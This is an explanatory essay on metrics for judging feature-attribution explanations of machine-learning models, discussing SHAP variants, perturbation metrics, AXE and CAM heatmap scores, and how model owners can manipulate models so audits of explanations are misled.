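A small example shows how the limit arises. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 0 or 1, with both values equally common. The model outputs X₁ and ignores X₂. In the data, X₂ equals X₁ with probability c, where c is at least one half. An explanation names one feature, and the metric scores it by how often the best guess from that feature matches the model's output. Naming X₁ scores 1. Naming X₂ scores c, because the best guess is that the output equals X₂, which is right with probability c.

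| c | Score for naming X₁ | Score for naming X₂ | Rows per 1,000 where X₁ and X₂ differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 250 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rawal and colleagues illustrate AXE with a case like the one in the top row. They draw 5,000 points from each of four clusters centred on the corners of a square, and their model uses only the horizontal coordinate. For a point at the centre of one cluster, an explanation that names the horizontal coordinate scores about 1.0, and one that names the vertical coordinate scores about 0.5. This is the easiest setting for a real-data metric, because the unused feature carries no information about the prediction.

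The gap between the scores equals the share of real cases in which the two features differ, since only those cases show which feature the model follows. At c = 0.95, an auditor with 20 records has a 36% chance of seeing no such case. Explanations for individual people are even harder to tell apart. The correct explanation scores higher on average, but both explanations score 1 for the 95% of people whose features match, because guessing from X₂ also gives the right answer for them.

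A false explanation can also score higher than every correct one. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of three independent yes-or-no features, and the data contain a fourth column that records the result of that vote. Each of the three features matches the model's output 75% of the time, while the fourth column, which the model doesn't use, always matches it. A metric that scores explanations only by how well their top feature predicts the output will therefore give the highest score to the one that names the unused column.

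### When two features always match

At c = 1, the only rows in the data are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Frye and colleagues describe such data as satisfying a constraint, which here is X₁ = X₂, and spliced inputs violate it. An auditor can still query the model on (1, 0). This query distinguishes a model that copies X₁ from one that copies X₂, because the first returns 1 and the second returns 0.

But a manipulator can choose the model's answers to such queries freely without changing a single real decision. Consider a mixed program that copies X₁ when the two inputs match, as they do for every real person, and copies X₂ when they differ:

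| X₁ | X₂ | In the data? | Copies X₁ | Copies X₂ | Mixed program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical, so the mixed program and the model that copies X₂ give the same output on every possible input. By the reasoning of test A, the explanation naming X₁ should score higher for the mixed program, because that program decides every real case by X₁. By the reasoning of test B, the explanation naming X₂ should score higher for the model that copies X₂. A metric that uses only inputs and outputs must score the two identically and therefore fail one of the tests, even if it queries all four inputs.

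In this example, "uses X₁ on real data" therefore describes how a program computes the input-output function, not the function itself. A programmer could replace the mixed program with the single instruction "return X₂" without changing any output, so an auditor would have to look inside the program to know which one the bank runs. Slack's models avoid this problem when the foil is unrelated to race, because the outputs on many real records then show whether the model follows race or the foil.

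Many researchers want explainers to ignore differences of this kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists "implementation invariance" among the standard axioms for attribution methods. This axiom requires that models that compute the same function receive the same attributions, so an explainer that satisfies it must give the same attributions for the mixed program and the model that copies X₂.

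Two of Rawal and colleagues' principles also conflict in this example. Replacing a model that copies X₁ with one that copies X₂ changes only the off-data outputs. Under on-manifold evaluation, the scores should therefore stay the same, but under model relativism, a different explanation should now score highest. Both principles can hold only if "internal mechanism" means something that inputs and outputs don't reveal, in which case a metric needs more than inputs and outputs to detect it.

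### True to the model or true to the data

The same conflict underlies a long dispute about how SHAP should fill in the features it leaves out. Conditional Shapley values fill them in from people who share the known feature values, while marginal (also called interventional) Shapley values use everyone.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how the conditional and marginal methods differ when c = 1. The average output is 0.5, and the task is to explain an output of 1 for the input (1, 1). Under the conditional method, learning that X₂ = 1 reveals that X₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. X₂ gets a credit of 0.5 if it is learned before X₁ and 0 if it is learned after, for an average of 0.25. Under the marginal method, X₁ still varies as it does in the whole population after X₂ is learned, so the expected output stays at 0.5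 and X₂ gets no credit.

The same calculation for other values of c gives X₂ a conditional value of (c − 0.5)/2:

| c | Conditional values (X₁, X₂) | Marginal values (X₁, X₂) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.5, 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.275, 0.225 | 0.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

The methods agree only when the features are independent, which Sarpong and Commey note is true in general.

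Janzing and colleagues think the marginal values are right. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. It may be impossible to change a person's X₂ without changing X₁, but anyone can enter a different number for X₂ alone. Because the entered numbers cause the output, they argue, an explanation of the program should measure the effects of those numbers. Lundberg and Lee's theory called for conditional values, which their software approximated with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to bring the approximation closer to the conditional values.

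This argument is good if we want to know what the program would do with any numbers at all. It is weaker against a manipulator, who can make the typed numbers have misleading effects. For the mixed program, the marginal method credits only X₂, although the program reads its answer from X₁ for every real person.

Chen and colleagues offer evidence in favor of conditional values. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because the conditional values also credited genes that the model had dropped. This helps a biologist looking for the genes behind the response, but it doesn't help a borrower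 understand why a model refused a loan, because dropped features have no effect on the model's output.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice a catch-22. The conditional method avoids off-data inputs but requires an additional model of how the features relate to one another.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which fills in features as the marginal method does but discards any resulting combinations that fall outside the data distribution. In the two-feature example with c below 1, every combination occurs in the data. If ManifoldShap keeps them all, it gives X₂ a value of 0. At c = 1 it discards (0, 1) and (1, 0), and X₂'s value jumps to 0.25, the same as under the conditional method. At c = 0.95, its answer depends on whether someone counts a combination found in 2.5% of records as realistic. ManifoldShap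 resists off-data manipulation, but it can't show which of two perfectly matched features the model uses.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead multiplies the model's output by the density of the data at each input, so unusual inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model outputs exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x₁ and leaves an expression in x₂, so the method gives no credit to x₁, the only feature the model uses.

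The two groups also disagree about whether conditional values are safe from manipulation. Taufiq and colleagues say that changes outside the data distribution cannot affect these values. Yeh and colleagues say that manipulators can exploit them through regions where data are scarce. Both can be right, because those regions still contain some data, and changing the model's outputs there can affect the conditional average.

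### A related proposition about fairness

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, state a limit that sounds similar. They call an explainer fair for a model if people with the same relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations whatever their protected group. Their proposition is that, for any explainer with access only to a model's inputs and outputs, there are two models for which it gives the same overall distribution of explanations, even though it is fair for one and unfair for the other.

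The proof sketch does not establish this. It starts from an unfair model and builds a version that behaves the same way on real data but answers like a fair model wherever the explainer queries it. The explainer then gives each person the same explanation for this version as for the fair model. But the definition depends only on the explanations, so either both models meet it or both violate it.

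The proposition as worded is also false for some explainers. An explainer that gives everyone the same explanation meets the definition for every model, so no model violates it.

If "unfair" described how the model treats real people rather than the explanations they receive, the sketch would instead show that an unfair model can give an explainer harmless answers, as Slack's models do. That still differs from the limit that test B exposes, because the sketch doesn't require the fair and unfair models to agree on real data. An auditor who compared their real decisions might tell them apart. The sketch also relies on the auditor querying only some inputs, whereas the mixed program defeats an auditor who queries all of them.

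### Metrics that reverse each other's rankings

To show that metrics can disagree even without a manipulator, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features that gives a score of 20 when all four are on. They compare three explanations of that score, each with a different pair of features at the top, using three measures:

- Infidelity checks whether each attribution matches the drop in the score when that feature alone is switched off.
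- Sufficiency is the drop when only the top two features stay on.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top two features are switched off.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure gives a different explanation the best score. Switching off feature 3 alone causes a drop of 2 points and switching off feature 4 alone causes a drop of 1, but switching off both causes a drop of 19. Infidelity does not capture that joint effect because, in this set-up, it switches off one feature at a time.

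The calculations are exact, so more data or better sampling would not settle the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Anyone measuring it has to choose which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results.

They argue that what an explanation is used for can justify some of these choices. A notice of refusal explains why a bank turned an applicant down, so it makes sense to compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified. The official interpretation of Regulation B includes a similar comparison among its examples. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows comparison with a barely qualified applicant, but their example uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

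How to divide a joint effect between factors is also an open choice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure gives each of the first two factors 2 points, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

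This argument explains why metrics disagree, but the limit on matched models still applies. Every measure that Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct works from the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones, so none could distinguish the mixed program from the model that copies X₂. The open choices also allow manipulation without altering the model or the explainer, because a lender who chooses the measure after seeing the results can pick whichever one favours the explanation it wants to give.

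## Why can perturbation metrics be fooled?

Agreement metrics need a reference explanation, and researchers can't get one directly from a neural network, so they usually score explanations with perturbation metrics instead. These metrics change or remove features and measure how much the model's output changes. If late payments decided a refusal, changing them should affect the output much more than changing the other features.

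The main way to fool a perturbation metric is to change how the model treats the altered inputs the metric uses. These inputs are often unlike any real case, so the model's owner can do this without changing any real decisions. Some of these metrics can also be fooled without tampering with the model, because an explanation that highlights almost everything can get a nearly perfect score.

### Five perturbation metrics

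Let m(x) be the model's output for a case x, S the features an explanation ranks highest, and φ the explanation's full list of attributions. E stands for an average over random changes.

- Prediction gap on important features (PGI) = E |m(x) − m(x′)|, where x′ is x with random noise added to the features in S. Higher is better.
- Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average with the noise added to every feature outside S. Lower is better.
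- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without S). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(S alone). Lower is better.
- Infidelity = E [φ·I − (m(x) − m(x − I))]², where I is a random change to the input and φ·I is the drop in output that the attribution predicts for it. Lower is better.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) used an early form of PGU to check whether explanations were equally good for different groups of people. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark that scores six explainers with PGI, PGU and other metrics. According to *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024), some researchers compute PGI for one fixed set of features and others average it over many sets.

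Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from text classification, where removing a feature means deleting a word. A loan model can't process a blank field, so the removed value needs a substitute, such as the average.

The refused applicant from the bank's table has a score 1.2 above average. Late payments contribute +1.0, debt +0.4 and credit history −0.2. The table below shows the scores of three explanations that each attribute the whole 1.2 to one feature. PGI and PGU add noise with a standard deviation of one unit (one payment, one percentage point or one year). The other metrics reset features to their averages, and infidelity resets one randomly chosen feature at a time.

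| Metric | Late payments | Debt | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| PGU (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

All five metrics rank late payments first. PGI and PGU then rank credit history above debt, and the other three reverse that order. One reason is the size of the noise, because a year of credit history moves the score more than a percentage point of debt does. With noise of ten percentage points, debt's PGI would be 0.32. PGI also rates an explanation higher for any change in the output, in either direction, so it treats credit history as partly responsible for the refusal even though a long history helped this applicant.

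### Metrics that share an explainer's assumptions

Perturbation metrics can be circular: as Rawal and colleagues showed, a metric built like LIME gives LIME the best possible score. The same holds for other explainers. The metrics in question add up the errors that an attribution makes in predicting the model's outputs on artificial neighbours n of a case x:

loss(φ) = Σ F( m(n), m(x) + φ·(n − x) )

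F is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The choice of F and the neighbours determines which explainer scores best, regardless of how the model behaves on real cases. With squared error and Gaussian noise, LIME scores best, but as the noise shrinks towards zero, the best attribution becomes the gradient. If the neighbours mix the case's own values with the dataset's averages in the right proportions, the best attribution becomes SHAP.

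Infidelity fits this description exactly. If the noise on each feature is independent with mean zero and variance σ², the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives feature j the value

φⱼ = E [ Iⱼ (m(x) − m(x − I)) ] / σ²

This is the slope that a linear regression would find. The term m(x) drops out because it is constant and the noise averages zero, so the decision about the real applicant does not affect which attribution scores best. If model m′ from test A classifies all the noisy copies as artificial, the best-scoring attribution describes the model's income rule and gives sex a value of zero.

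The argument is weaker for PGI, which measures only how far the output moves and doesn't compare a predicted change with an observed one. Rawal and colleagues treat PGI as nearly interchangeable with LIME, and say in their 2026 paper that the right choice of perturbation makes it emulate LIME or SHAP exactly. But PGI can score LIME's explanation below another one. Suppose a model outputs x₁² + 0.1x₂ and the case is (0, 0). With noise of standard deviation 1, PGI is 1.0 for an explanation that names x₁ and 0.08 for one that names x₂. LIME gives x₁ a coefficient of zero, because the output rises equally on both sides, so it ranks x₂ first.

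Like LIME, PGI runs the model on noisy copies of the case. A model that treats those copies differently can mislead both, although the effect on PGI is erratic. Suppose m′ refuses two women because of their sex. Any noise makes a record look artificial, and adding noise to income moves each woman across the income rule's cut-off 30% of the time.

| | Income rule's decision at her real income | PGI for naming sex | PGI for naming income |
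| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First woman | Refuse | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second woman | Accept | 1 | 0.7 |

Noise on the first woman's sex triggers the income rule, which also refuses her, so the output doesn't change and the false explanation scores higher. For the second woman the true explanation scores higher, but only because the noise made her record look artificial, which changed the output. Noise on a column that neither rule uses would also have scored 1. Averaged over many such women, the true explanation scores higher on PGI only if the income rule would have accepted more than half of them. This fits what Rawal and colleagues found on Slack's models, where the true explanation scored higher on PGI in some tests and the false one in others.

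### How much noise to add

PGI can also fail to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one when the model has not been manipulated. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, the data form four clusters centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 if the horizontal coordinate is above zero and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names the vertical coordinate has a PGI of zero however much noise one adds. An explanation that names the horizontal coordinate should score higher, but the output changes only if the noise is −2 or lower. If the noise never goes that low, this explanation also scores zero.

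PGI for the correct explanation is the probability that a normal variable falls more than 2/σ standard deviations below its mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The last column of the table below gives the share of noisy points whose horizontal coordinate is within one unit of a cluster centre, which roughly measures how many still resemble the data.

| σ | PGI, horizontal | PGI, vertical | Noisy points near a cluster |
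| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0 | 32% |

At σ = 0.5, an auditor who drew 1,000 noisy points would almost certainly see no change in the output and so score both explanations zero. When the noise is large enough to make the difference easy to see, most of the points lie outside the clusters. Rawal and colleagues object that choosing the right amount of noise would require knowing which explanation to expect. They also found PGI unstable at high noise levels.

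The example is less damaging than it looks. PGI never ranks the wrong explanation first here, and some of the noisy points that change the output are realistic. At σ = 4, about two in five land near the clusters on the left. The scores of zero also depend on the model outputting only 0 or 1. Dai and colleagues calculate the gap from predicted probabilities, which usually change a little even when the decision doesn't. If this model output a probability that rose smoothly with the horizontal coordinate, such as a standard logistic curve, the correct explanation would have a PGI of roughly 0.04 at σ = 0.5. The amount of noise would still affect the score, but the auditor could tell the two explanations apart with noise small enough to keep the points near the data.

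### Raising the score without changing a real prediction

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) provides the cleanest controlled test. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The study uses ERASER, a benchmark that scores explanations of text classifiers by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Each explanation is a set of highlighted words, in this case the 10% with the highest attributions.

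They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. For each classifier and method of highlighting, they trained a detector to tell whole texts from two kinds of fragment: the highlighted words alone, and the text with those words deleted. The detector also learned which label the original text had received. The wrapper then does one of three things:

- It passes a whole text to the original classifier and returns the usual prediction.
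- It gives highlighted words alone a confidence of 1 in the original label.
- It gives a text without its highlighted words a confidence of 0 in the original label.

Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after someone deletes the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this review.

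Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both metrics. If the classifier's confidence in its prediction on the whole text is c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c because confidence can't fall below 0, and reversed sufficiency can't exceed 1 − c because confidence can't rise above 1. The two scores therefore add up to at most 1.

The table shows the results for Movies, a dataset of film reviews. Attention highlights the words the network weighted most internally. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual input.

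| Source of highlights | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sum before | Sum after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 in every row, with and without the wrapper. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident, on average, without the highlighted words, so the wrapper could lower that figure a lot. It was already 85.8% confident with only the highlighted words, which left less room to improve sufficiency.

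On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the summed score for LIME's highlights rose from 0.16 to 1.00, the theoretical maximum. The detector for that run was 99.8% accurate. For Movies with attention, the detector was 93.3% accurate, which helps explain why the sum reached only 0.80.

Random highlights with the wrapper scored higher on Movies than any real method without it. However, the published results for random highlights are identical on Movies and BoolQ in every column except F1. This looks like a copying error, so the figures 0.01 and 0.65 may belong to only one of the datasets. The rise for attention doesn't depend on these figures. Attention's explanation also most clearly stays the same, because its highlights come from one run on the whole review. In contrast, LIME runs the model on altered copies, and the detector might misclassify some of them as fragments.

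A person reading the explanation wants to know how the model classified a real review. For real reviews, the wrapper just calls the original classifier, so by the reasoning of test A, the same explanation of the same decision should keep its score. This holds even though the metric arguably describes the wrapped model correctly, since deleting the highlighted words does make that model's confidence collapse.

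Hsia and colleagues used each wrapper with only one source of highlights and compared scores with and without it, so their experiment doesn't show that the wrapper can make a false explanation score higher than a true one for the same model. A manipulator could build the detector around the false highlights, but that might also raise the true explanation's score, since a detector that reacts to the gaps left by one set of missing words may also react to those left by another. Even so, anyone who compares a score of 0.89 with a published score of 0.18 for a similar classifier would be badly misled.

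Hsia and colleagues don't regard this as cheating. They argue that benchmarks are meant to make people compete, and that competing on a good one produces real progress, as it did in image recognition. They also inflated scores on a second benchmark, EVAL-X, by a different method.

### A heatmap that highlights the whole image

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) fooled a metric with a deliberately useless explanation, without altering the model. Class activation mapping (CAM) explains an image classifier with a heatmap that combines the patterns one of the network's layers detects. CAM methods, such as Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, differ mainly in how they weight those patterns.

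Researchers often scored these heatmaps by multiplying each image by its heatmap, which left only the highlighted parts visible, and running the classifier on the result. Average Drop is the average percentage of its confidence that the classifier loses, and is similar to sufficiency. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which confidence rises.

Poppi and colleagues built Fake-CAM, which highlights every pixel except the one in the top left corner. They compared it with real methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Here are some of the results for two networks:

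| Heatmap | Average Drop, VGG-16 (lower is better) | Average Drop, ResNet-50 | Average Increase, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Average Increase, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 0.38 | 45.51 | 47.54 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 8.61 | 24.75 | 46.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 12.82 | 20.10 | 40.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 32.99 | 5.92 | 24.27 |

The classifier receives almost the same image as before, so its confidence barely drops. Removing one corner pixel presumably raises its confidence about as often as it lowers it, which would explain an Average Increase just under 50%.

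Fake-CAM had the best Average Drop on all six networks. It also had the best Average Increase on four of them, but Score-CAM beat it on ResNet-101 (47.93 to 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 to 42.43). These figures come from Poppi and colleagues, who nevertheless write that Fake-CAM had the best Average Increase on all six. Fake-CAM did much worse on deletion, which removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly confidence falls. On VGG-16 it scored 32.87, where lower is better, against 9.52 for Score-CAM. Deletion depends on the order of the pixels, and Fake-CAM ranks nearly all of them as equally important.

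An explanation that highlights every word would also score well on sufficiency, because keeping every word leaves the prediction unchanged, and on comprehensiveness, because removing every word leaves the classifier with no text to classify. Fixing the share of words highlighted, as Hsia and colleagues did at 10%, prevents this.

Poppi and colleagues instead proposed ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities: 1 minus the Average Drop, 1 minus the share of the image that the heatmap highlights, and how closely the method reproduces the same heatmap from the masked image. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. Fake-CAM highlights the whole image, which makes the second quantity nearly zero, so its ADCC was 0.01 out of 100.

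Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, fooled ADCC with another useless heatmap. HalfCAM gives every pixel a value of 0.5, apart from one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying an image by this heatmap mostly darkens it, and ADCC treats the heatmap as highlighting half the image. If the classifier lost no confidence and the heatmap stayed the same when recomputed on the darkened image, ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 75 out of 100, close to the 75.86 that Grad-CAM++ scored on ResNet-50 in Poppi and colleagues' experiments. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Domeniconi and colleagues found that HalfCAM's scores were comparable to those of real methods.

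Fake-CAM and HalfCAM are certainly wrong, because neither depends on what the network does. It is less clear whether SHAPE is wrong. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) introduces this method, which hides random parts of an image 6,000 times and scores each region by how much the output changes when that region is hidden. The heatmaps are scattered blotches that people can't make sense of, but on ResNet-101 they scored better than Grad-CAM's on deletion (0.088 against 0.174, where lower is better). They also scored better on insertion, which restores pixels in order of importance (0.844 against 0.687, where higher is better).

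Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that such metrics need human judgement alongside them. But they describe SHAPE as faithful to the model, and a network may well depend on scattered pixels. Their result shows that the metrics don't favour plausible explanations, and a test of faithfulness shouldn't. It is also another example of circularity, since SHAPE and deletion both measure the effect of hiding pixels. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) makes the circularity deliberate. Its system, SyCAM, generates heatmap formulas to suit whichever metric the user chooses. If the user chose Average Drop, formulas that leave most of the image visible would have an advantage.

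### Replacing features with realistic values

One remedy is to make the altered inputs look more like real ones. Remove and Debias (ROAD) does this for images by filling in removed pixels from their surroundings, with a little noise. It removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The score is the average difference in the classifier's confidence:

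ROAD = average of [ m(least important removed) − m(most important removed) ]

HalfCAM gives nearly every pixel the same value, so the two orders for removing pixels are arbitrary and should lower the model's confidence by about the same amount. Domeniconi and colleagues found that ROAD gave low scores to HalfCAM, to a heatmap like Fake-CAM and to random values on all four networks they tried.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tested ROAD against known answers. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds for every kind of shape came from the same collection, so they gave no clue to the answer. The networks identified about 99% of the shapes correctly, so the correct heatmap should lie on the shape, or on part of it, such as a corner. The team then ran ten explainers and checked how closely each metric's scores tracked the similarity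 between the heatmaps and the true shapes. Average Drop's scores tracked it least closely.

ARCC did best. Domeniconi and colleagues made it by replacing Average Drop with ROAD in the formula for ADCC. ROAD uses only the ranking of pixels by heatmap value, so stretching or squeezing the values without changing that ranking doesn't affect its score. ARCC's score also depends on the values themselves. On a second dataset, of synthetic birds, ROAD and ARCC did about equally well, but the reference score there depends partly on the effect of removing parts of the bird, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with the shapes.

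All these networks were unaltered, so the experiments don't show whether an altered network could recognise ROAD's inputs. It probably could in some cases, because an image with 80% of its pixels estimated from their neighbours will usually be smoother than a photograph.

If the replacement values were perfectly realistic, however, the metric would pass test A, because m and m′ treat all realistic inputs alike. It would also lose most of its ability to distinguish correlated features. The earlier model copies X₁ and ignores X₂, and the two features match with probability c. For a person with the record (1, 1), a realistic replacement for X₁ is drawn from people who also have X₂ = 1. The replacement equals 0 with probability 1 − c, so the prediction gap is 1 − c for naming X₁ and zero for naming X₂. At c = 0.95, the correct explanation's gap is only 0.05 larger, the same margin as with a metric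 that uses only real rows.

The margin disappears at c = 1, when ethnicity and postal district always match. The only realistic replacement for a person's district is then the district they already have, so neither m₁ nor m₂ changes its output. The metric therefore gives both explanations a score of zero under both models and fails test B.

### Training models on masked inputs

The other remedy changes the model so that altered inputs resemble its training data. An early version removes the most important features from the whole dataset, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. In the bank's case, a model retrained without ethnicity could use the postal district instead and be exactly as accurate, which would make ethnicity look irrelevant to m₁.

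Masked training avoids retraining for each explanation. The developer hides random parts of the training examples from the start, so the model learns what to predict when information is missing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, this way in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model learns by restoring words replaced with a mask symbol, and the share of masked words varies from none to all. A word's attribution is the drop in the output's score when the mask symbol replaces that word.

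According to Madsen and colleagues, a faithful attribution must meet two conditions. Training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs (validity), and the attribution must correctly predict the alteration's effect (agreement). Masked training provides validity. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the constraint doesn't seem to make a model useless.

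Attributions can disagree with a model's behavior even when the model has seen plenty of masked text in training and responds sensibly to it. If an attribution is the measured drop in the model's score when one word is masked, it is correct for that word by definition, but it may not be correct for several words at once. Suppose a review calls a film both "great" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. Masking one of them changes nothing, so each gets an attribution of zero, and their sum predicts no change when both are masked. Masking both might reverse the verdict, so adding up the attributions can mislead.

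Madsen and colleagues also note that models with equal accuracy can work differently and receive contradictory attributions. Their recipe uses the same mask symbol and attribution method for every model, but separate training runs still produce different parameters.

Masked training also makes test B harder. When ethnicity is masked, the best available prediction uses the postal district, so a well-trained model learns to use the district. It likewise learns to use ethnicity when the district is masked. Two models could then rely on different columns when both are visible but still give the same answers whichever column an auditor hides.

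The method is also weak against a dishonest owner. A masked input may be familiar to the model, but it is still easy to tell from a real one because it contains the mask symbol. Hsia and colleagues had to train a detector to recognise fragments of reviews, whereas the owner of a mask-trained model could write a wrapper that looks for the symbol. Every prediction on unmasked text would stay the same.

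## Does a metric confined to real data catch the manipulated explanation?

Manipulators can fool perturbation metrics because these metrics run the model on altered inputs. AXE uses only the outputs the model has already given for real cases, and checks whether the features named in an explanation are enough to predict them. In the published tests, AXE scored the correct explanation above the manipulated one every time. However, each model in those tests decided real cases by a single feature, which is the easiest situation for AXE.

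### How AXE scores an explanation

AXE is short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation". Rawal and colleagues built it on the idea that important features should predict a model's output better than unimportant ones do. The algorithm needs a dataset, the model's output for every row, and an explanation for every row. It then does the following for each row:

1. Keep the n features with the largest attributions in that row's explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs.
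2. Reduce the whole dataset to those n columns.
3. Find the k rows most similar to this one in the reduced data, and let them vote. Each row's vote is the output the model gave for it, whatever the true outcome was.
4. Compare the result of the vote with the model's output for this row.

The score is the share of rows for which the vote was right.

Suppose a bank refuses every woman and accepts every man, and an auditor wants to score explanations of the decision about applicant A.

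| Applicant | Sex | Income (thousands) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Woman | 30 | Refused |
| B | Woman | 62 | Refused |
| C | Woman | 45 | Refused |
| D | Woman | 18 | Refused |
| E | Man | 29 | Accepted |
| F | Man | 33 | Accepted |
| G | Man | 70 | Accepted |

Let n be 1 and k be 3. If the explanation names sex, A's nearest neighbours are the other three women. The bank refused all of them, so the vote is right. If the explanation names income, her nearest neighbours are E, F and D. The bank accepted two of the three, so the vote is wrong.

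With n = 2, the score of an explanation that names both features can depend on their units. If sex is 0 or 1 and income is in thousands, a difference in sex counts only as much as a difference of one thousand in income. A's nearest neighbours are again E, F and D, and the vote is wrong. If the auditor first divides each column by its standard deviation, the nearest neighbours are the three women and the vote is right. The published algorithm does not rescale the features, so the auditor has to do it beforehand.

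For a single case, the score can also be the share of neighbours that agree with the model. Rawal and colleagues seem to use this version for the diabetic patient whose four explanations contradicted one another. With n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. A majority vote would have given the first three the same score.

To avoid choosing n, an auditor can compute the score for every n from 1 to the total number of features and take the area under the curve, which is roughly the average score. The last point never helps to distinguish explanations, because every explanation includes all the features at that point.

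### A separate neighbour model for each explanation

Building one neighbour model for the whole dataset would be simpler, but it would measure which features matter overall rather than whether each explanation is right about its own case.

Suppose a bank judges applicants under 30 only by late payments and everyone else only by heavy debt. Half of the applicants are under 30, half have late payments and half have heavy debt, and none of these facts is related to the others. The correct explanation for a decision is late payments for applicants under 30 and heavy debt for everyone else.

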